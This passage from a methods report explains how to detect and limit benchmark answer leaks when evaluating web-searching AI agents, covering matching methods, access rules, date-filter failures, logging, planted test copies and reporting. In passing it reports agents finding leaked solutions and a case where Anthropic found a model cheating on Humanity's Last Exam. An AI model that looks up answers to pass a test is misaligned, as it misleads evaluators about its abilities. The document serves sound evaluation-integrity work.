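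Exact matches also take less compute to find and are easier to inspect. An embedding score of 0.87 doesn't show which sentence caused it, and a judge's explanation may be wrong even when its verdict is right. A shared run of 40 distinctive tokens needs little explanation. The exact rule in Xin's test also produced no false positives.

The table compares the methods on different kinds of leak. Researchers have measured few of these combinations on retrieval logs, so most entries are inferences from how the methods work. "Question only" means a method can find a page with the test question but cannot determine whether the page answers it.

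| Method | Exact copy of a long solution | New names or spacing | Restructured code | Another programming language | Description in prose | Answer of a few words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ten-token check | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Normalised tokens | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Syntax-tree fingerprints | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Substring and approximate matching | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | Question only |
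| Embeddings | Yes, with many false alarms | Usually, with many false alarms | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Question only |
| Equivalence tests | Yes, if the code runs | Yes, if the code runs | Yes, if the code runs | Yes, if the code runs | No | No |
| Language-model judge | Yes | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |

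## How should a leak check be run and reported?

The procedure below starts before the run because the log may lack much of what the agent read if an evaluator waits until afterward to think about leaks. No published audit of search logs appears to include the steps marked as proposals.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide what the agent may reach | Published practice at CAISI and Anthropic |
| 2. Store raw page text and the output of every tool | Extends CAISI's review of full transcripts |
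| 3. Match the question and the solution at several lengths | Published by Dammu for questions and short answers |
| 4. Read the closest near-matches by hand | Proposal |
| 5. Plant known copies and count how many the check flags | Proposal, based on Kaur's argument for positive controls |
| 6. Re-run flagged tasks without the leaked page | Published practice at Anthropic, and by Han and colleagues |
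| 7. Report the settings, the results and the measured sensitivity | Partly recommended by Han and colleagues, extended here with sensitivity |

### Deciding what the agent may reach

Each way of restricting access leaves some leaks open and makes the test less like real use.

| Access rule | Cost to realism | Leaks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access | High if people normally look things up for such tasks | Answers in the model's memory or the test environment |
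| Short list of allowed sites | Moderate, because the agent loses every unlisted source | Answers on the allowed sites |
| Fixed document collection | Moderate, because the collection is smaller than the web and never changes | Answers already in the collection |
| Date cut-off | Low, unless the task needs recent information | Pages with wrong dates or later updates, and solutions older than the cut-off |
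| Denylist | Low, unless it includes useful sites | Copies on every site that the evaluator did not list |

Removing internet access can change what a test measures. Han and colleagues found that Sonar Deep Research scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it. Leaks on Hugging Face explain little of that difference, since blocking the site lowered scores only modestly.

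CAISI sets internet access by type of task. It keeps coding tests offline but allows packages and approved sites in cybersecurity tests, where it had seen agents go online for legitimate reasons. For example, they read software documentation or, in cryptography challenges, used FactorDB, a database of factorised numbers. CAISI also found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from their published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify whether to allow access.

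A list of allowed sites works only if the benchmark's sources are not on it, as Valyu's leaks on PubMedQA show. Wang and colleagues give that leak rate as 78% in the main text but 65 out of 100 in the appendix. A denylist can block useful evidence, because many of the sites that leak answers are also good sources. Blocking Wikipedia, for example, would stop many leaks on SQuAD but also remove the evidence an agent is supposed to find. An evaluator who uses a denylist should apply it to both searching and opening pages, as Anthropic does, since an agent can open an address that no search returned.

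The agent's instructions should match these restrictions. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software vulnerabilities, CAISI had prohibited agents from looking up any additional information about the vulnerability. But it thought they could reasonably download the affected program's source code, as a human researcher would. The new rule allows agents to download source code but prohibits looking up detailed analyses and exploit code.

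### Why date cut-offs leak

A date cut-off seems well suited to blocking leaks that appear after a benchmark's release. When Han and colleagues limited Perplexity's agents to pages from before each benchmark came out, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. However, Perplexity told them that the filter relies on the dates in a page's metadata and may not exclude pages without them.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date filters fail. They took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and used the filters to search for pages from before each question opened. A language model then judged whether the pages contained later information. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

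One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The date filter let through a 2016 article, but a "related articles" box on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages had new text under an old publication date. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

These leaks made a model look much better at forecasting. El Lahib and colleagues measured its predictions with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. On 93 questions with a revealed answer, the model scored 0.24 when it saw only pages without later information and 0.11 when it saw the pages with strong or direct leaks.

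Even a perfect date filter would let through solutions published before the benchmark, such as the bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified and the walkthroughs for Cybench.

### Building a fixed document collection

Live search results change between runs. *CAFE* (2026), a paper on training search agents, notes that live search makes evaluations realistic but hard to control and reproduce. With a fixed collection, every agent searches the same pages.

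*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides such a collection for BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the questions with their answers and had it search for supporting pages. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence and searching for what was missing. The researchers then added distracting pages from Google searches about parts of each question.

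The collection has 100,195 documents but covers only 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The researchers dropped the rest, mostly because o3 found no evidence, a page would not download or the students could not confirm the answer. The questions they kept may therefore be easier than the full set.

The search software also affects the results. GPT-5 answered 56% of the questions correctly with a keyword search and 70% with a search based on embeddings. To save money, Chen and colleagues showed agents only the first 512 tokens of each result. When they let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35% to 44%. An evaluator who uses a fixed collection should report the search software and any limit on how much of each document agents can read.

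A larger collection is closer to the real web. When Chen and colleagues made their collection almost 100 times larger, the accuracy of two models changed by one to three points. But neither model answered more than about 10% of the questions correctly, so this is weak evidence about strong agents. *CORE* (2026), a paper on search agents, uses about 6 million Wikipedia articles for one version of BrowseComp and 553 million web documents for another.

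A fixed collection also simplifies the leak check, because the evaluator can search all of it once for test questions and reference solutions before any agent uses it. The check is worth doing because a collection gathered from web searches may include pages that quote the benchmark.

### Recording what the agent reads

The software that runs the agent's tools should keep the log, not the agent. *Agent2World* prompts its Deep Researcher to record each page's title, address, access date and three key facts. The Deep Researcher's published report on CliffWalking gives an access date of 1 June 2024 but cites documentation dated 1 January 2025.

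For every page, the log should include the address, the time, the text as downloaded and the text that reached the model. It should also include search queries and snippets, command-line output, installed packages and the files the agent opened.

Storage space is rarely a good reason to keep less of the page text. Documents in BrowseComp-Plus average about 32,000 characters, so the plain text of 100 pages of that length for each of 1,000 tasks would take about 3 gigabytes.

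Complete logs also let an evaluator repeat the check with better methods. After publishing results for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its detection software, found three more cases of cheating on Humanity's Last Exam, and lowered the model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### Matching questions, solutions and near-misses

Dammu applies five matching rules, including shared runs of 8 words, 13 words and 50 characters, and flags a question if any rule finds a match. He runs this check on the question alone and again on the question with its answer.

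For short answers, a leak check should require both the question and the answer to match. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports web searches for 513 MMLU questions, in which the text of the correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of the questions. Only 13.8% also met the second condition, that the results contain more than 30% of the question's 8-word runs. Many of the other answers were probably common words or numbers that appeared by coincidence. The paper calls its rule conservative because it can miss paraphrased questions.

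For long solutions, an evaluator could search for runs of 8, 10 and 13 tokens, both before and after normalising the code. It would also help to record the longest run that each log shares with its reference solution, sort the tasks by that length and read the top 20 by hand. A copy with renamed identifiers might share only seven tokens in a row with the solution, but a person would recognise it. If the last few of those 20 still look suspicious, the evaluator should read further down the list.

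The check should cover every run, because leaks can be concentrated in one agent. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and organise the papers for a literature survey. An agent that retrieves the published survey could copy its reference list, so *TaxoBench* checked all 504 runs, by seven agents on 72 surveys, for such retrievals. It found 119, including 77 from Qwen's agent and four from o3. Qwen's agent had 72 runs, so the total must count some runs more than once. An evaluator should therefore report the number of affected tasks as well as the number of matches.

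### Planting known copies

An evaluator can measure the check's sensitivity by planting altered copies of reference solutions and counting how many it flags. To use invented numbers, four versions of each of ten solutions would give 40 planted copies.

| Version | Planted | Flagged by the ten-token check |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 10 | 10 |
| Reformatted, with different spacing | 10 | 6 |
| Renamed variables | 10 | 2 |
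| Paraphrased in prose | 10 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 18 |

The overall sensitivity is 45%, but only if the four kinds of leak are equally common. If sₖ is the sensitivity for one kind and wₖ is its share of real leaks, the overall sensitivity is

s = Σ wₖsₖ.

A report should give the check's sensitivity to each kind of leak and show how the upper limit on the leak rate changes with the assumed mix of kinds, since nobody knows the true mix. If half of all leaks are verbatim, a fifth are reformatted, a fifth are renamed and a tenth are paraphrased, overall sensitivity is 66%, and finding no matches in 100 independent tasks would put the upper limit at 4.5%. If a denylist removes most of the exact copies, the shares might instead be 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Sensitivity would then be 28%, and the same result would put the limit at 10.5%.

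Ten copies of each kind give only a rough estimate. If the check flags six of the ten, that is compatible with a true sensitivity between 26% and 88%. To show with 95% confidence that the check catches at least 95% of verbatim copies, an evaluator would have to plant 59 copies, and the check would have to flag all of them.

How the evaluator makes and plants the copies also matters:

- The evaluator should make all the copies before running the check and keep every one, unlike Yang and colleagues, who dropped rewrites that a detector kept recognising.
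- Altered programs should still pass the benchmark's tests, because a broken copy may not reveal the solution.
- At least some copies should reach the log through the agent's own browsing tool. Pasting them into the finished log tests the comparison but would not reveal that the tool cuts off long pages.
- The copies should be on a private server, since putting them on the public web would create new leaks.
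- The evaluator should also plant harmless pages, such as official documentation and solutions to unrelated tasks, to measure false alarms.

### Re-running flagged tasks

If the check flags a task, the evaluator should search for other copies of the leaked page and block them all. The evaluator should then have the agent repeat the task several times with the page available and several times without it, keeping all other settings the same.

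Re-running tasks once can mislead if the evaluator selects only tasks the agent solved the first time, because their scores can only stay the same or fall. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 11 tasks. If it solves all 11 and then repeats them, it will solve eight or fewer on the second run 38% of the time, even if the leaks made no difference. Chance could therefore explain the three failures when Anthropic re-ran its 11 flagged BrowseComp problems.

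To correct for this, the evaluator can also use the new denylist to re-run solved tasks that the check did not flag. If the agent does as badly on these tasks as on the flagged ones, the leaks probably had little effect. This comparison is also a proposal.

The report should state how flagged problems count toward the final score. On BrowseComp, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers from its best single-agent setup as wrong without re-running the problems, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, it re-ran the 11 flagged problems and used the new results, which lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

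### What to report

Han and colleagues recommend that developers disclose their search filters, their method of checking for leaks and the results after countermeasures. The table adds the information needed to interpret a result of zero matches and compares this list with what *Agent2World* reports.

| Item | What to state | What *Agent2World* reports |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The full denylist or list of allowed sites, and how the evaluator enforced it | Examples of blocked sites and a rule in the prompt |
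| Log coverage | Which agents, tools and runs the log covers, and whether it shortens pages | Text retrieved by the Deep Researcher, without saying which model's runs |
| Comparison | Tokenizer, clean-up, n and the threshold for a match | Splitting at whitespace, n = 10, one shared run |
| Tasks | The number checked in each benchmark | 32, 18 and 101 |
| Hits | The number of flagged tasks, and the longest shared run for each task | No flagged tasks, no longest runs |
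| Sensitivity | Planted copies flagged, by kind | Not reported |
| Limit | The highest leak rate compatible with the result | Not reported |

An evaluator could report most of the missing items in a few sentences. Only measuring sensitivity requires a new experiment, which the evaluator could run after publication if they still had the logs.

### Publishing the logs

Outsiders can use published logs to find problems that the evaluator missed. The SWE-bench project hosts logs for entries on its leaderboard. People later discovered that agents could find solutions in a software project's stored history, and CAISI notes that these logs allowed them to assess the effect on the results.

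But publishing logs also spreads test questions and answers further. Han and colleagues released their complete logs despite this risk, but redacted the reasoning and answer in an example in their paper. Even publishing a denylist carries this risk, because readers can use it to find the answers.

The case for publishing the logs is strongest when the solutions are already public, as they are for the three benchmarks in *Agent2World*. The logs would add little to what an agent can already find, and outsiders could use other methods to test the claim of zero matches.

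For private benchmarks, CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative subset of tasks, which keeps the rest unseen. It also suggests that benchmark developers could share solutions only on request. Han and colleagues propose that companies with proprietary agents publish summaries of the runs. A summary protects trade secrets but leaves out text that a leak check must search, so an independent auditor would still need confidential access to the full logs.
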